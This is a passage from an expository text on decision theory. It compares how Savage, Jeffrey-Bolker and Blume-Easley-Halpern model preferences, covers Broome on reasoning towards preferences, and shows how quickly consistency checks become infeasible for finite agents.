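Savage's theory also requires preferences about impossible acts, even in a small world, because the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes. The cook faces two states and six outcomes, so there are 6² = 36 functions, which form 630 pairs. She can perform only three of the 36. She has no use for a preference about, for example, the function that gives her a six-egg omelette if the last egg is rotten and destroys her five good eggs if it is fine.

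Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker provided the axioms, avoids this. The agent ranks propositions, which can include propositions about her own actions, but she doesn't have to rank anything she thinks is impossible. One can therefore read the Jeffrey-Bolker framework as limiting an agent's attitudes to the propositions she can represent. The cook needs an attitude to "I break the egg into the saucer", but not to a miraculous omelette.

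Under the theory's main axiom, if the agent prefers p to q and the two can't both be true, "p or q" must rank between them. Someone who prefers the picnic to bowling, for instance, must rank "a picnic or bowling" below the picnic and above bowling. The axiom fits Jeffrey's averaging formula, which gave Jack's two scoops a value of 2.

The formula gives Jeffrey's theory an advantage over Savage's small worlds, because the right answer doesn't depend on how finely Jack divides the possibilities. If he divides "two scoops" further, according to whether he is on a diet, the weighted average still has to be 2. But this helps Jack only if his value for "two scoops" is the average of more specific values. If he has never formed those, nothing in his mind guarantees that they would average to 2 once he did.

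The framework can also require a very large set of propositions, because the set must include every combination of its members by "and", "or" and "not". Jack's four yes-or-no features give 16 worlds but 65,535 propositions that could be true, and these form about 2.1 billion pairs. Bolker's theorem requires still more, because it assumes complete preferences over a set in which every proposition divides into more specific ones without end, and no finite mind has such a set. Jack can use Jeffrey's formula on a few coarse propositions without meeting the theorem's conditions, but he then has to decide which propositions to include, much as Savage's agent has to choose a small world.

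### Acts as the agent describes them

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) start from the agent's own description of her choices. They point out that real choices don't come with a list of states and outcomes. An investor, for example, considers buying 100 shares, or buying them only if her broker recommends it. In their theory, the agent has preferences over simple programs of this kind, built from basic actions and yes-or-no tests.

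The cook has three basic actions. Suppose she also has one test, whether the egg smells bad. One of her programs is "if the egg smells bad, throw it away; otherwise break it into the bowl". She can pair each answer to the test with any of the three actions, so there are nine programs, and she could carry out any of them. The number grows quickly with more tests, but the theory doesn't require her to rank every program. It applies to whatever programs she considers, and it allows gaps in her preferences among them.

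Because preferences concern descriptions, the theory can also represent people who respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18 per cent when the results were given as the number of patients out of 100 who survived, and by 44 per cent when the same results were given as the number who died. In Savage's theory, the two versions would be one choice. For Blume and colleagues, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests, and the agent must treat them alike only if their equivalence is part of her own theory of the world.

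Their main requirement is a consistency condition called cancellation. Suppose a coin toss decides what someone drinks, and she likes coffee best, then tea, then water. She prefers coffee on heads and tea on tails to the reverse, and tea on heads and water on tails to the reverse. Both preferences suggest she thinks heads is more likely, since she wants the better drink on heads. But she also prefers water on heads and coffee on tails to the reverse, which suggests she thinks tails is more likely. These preferences need not violate transitivity. They conflict only when all three are taken together, and cancellation rules out that combination.

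If the agent's preferences satisfy a version of this condition that allows for gaps, a theorist can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that fit them. She will usually need several combinations of probability and utility, and the agent prefers one program to another only when every combination ranks it higher. To represent the gaps, the theorist can include in each state one way of completing the agent's preferences. She then describes an agent that can't compare two programs as if it were uncertain about its own preference between them.

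That description is mathematically convenient, but it is not evidence of a hidden preference. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that several representations may fit the same preferences, because a finite set of programs contains too little information to single one out. In one of their examples, any probability above 1/2 would fit the preferences. Their theory shows how much decision theory can do without attributing a ranking of worlds to the agent.

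### Reasoning towards a preference

However an agent describes her problem, she will sometimes meet a gap in her preferences that she wants to fill because it matters to her choice. She can often fill it by turning a hard comparison into an easier one. Mandler considers someone choosing between two jobs, one with a higher salary and the other with a shorter commute. Suppose the first pays $2,000 a year more but adds an hour's driving on each of 230 working days. That is about $8.70 for each extra hour of driving. If she would never drive for that amount, she now prefers the second job.

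In *Reasoning with Preferences?* (2006), John Broome asks whether people can reason their way to a preference. Rationality may require someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, but this requirement doesn't explain how she comes to satisfy it. She might reason about her own attitudes: "I prefer A to B and B to C, and rationality requires my preferences to be transitive." But this gives her only a belief about what rationality requires, which she could hold without preferring A to C. She could also satisfy the requirement by giving up one of her first two preferences.

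We usually reason without considering our own beliefs. Someone who thinks "it is raining, and if it is raining the grass is wet" concludes that the grass is wet by thinking about the rain. Broome asks whether we can reason with preferences in a similar way. The obvious attempt is "A is better than B, B is better than C, so A is better than C", but these sentences seem to express beliefs about what is good. If a preference is a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another, as Bradley holds, the agent reaches her preference by ordinary reasoning. If it is a separate state, such as a relative strength of desire, she needs a further step from the belief to the preference. That step may fail, as when a smoker concludes that stopping would be better but still prefers to smoke.

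On either account, reasoning needs premises, and Jack has none that would settle whether dieting is worse than risking his suit. He can imagine a week of salads and a trip to the dry cleaner's and see which bothers him more, but he is then forming a preference without deriving it from any premise.

He also can't check the new preference against all his others. To rule out a cycle of three worlds, he would have to consider each of the other 14 worlds. With ten features there would be 1,022 others, and with 150 features about 10⁴⁵. If he has only a few recorded comparisons, he could look for a chain of them that leads back to its start, but this check for transitivity would miss conflicts like the one about coffee, tea and water. Someone with 100 comparisons can form 161,700 groups of three and about 17 trillion groups of ten, and a conflict may appear only when all the comparisons in a group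 are taken together. A computer could instead solve a set of inequalities, as long as someone had written out all the comparisons. At an ice cream counter, Jack can only compare his new preference with the few things he remembers deciding about diets and clothes, and change one of them if he later finds a conflict.
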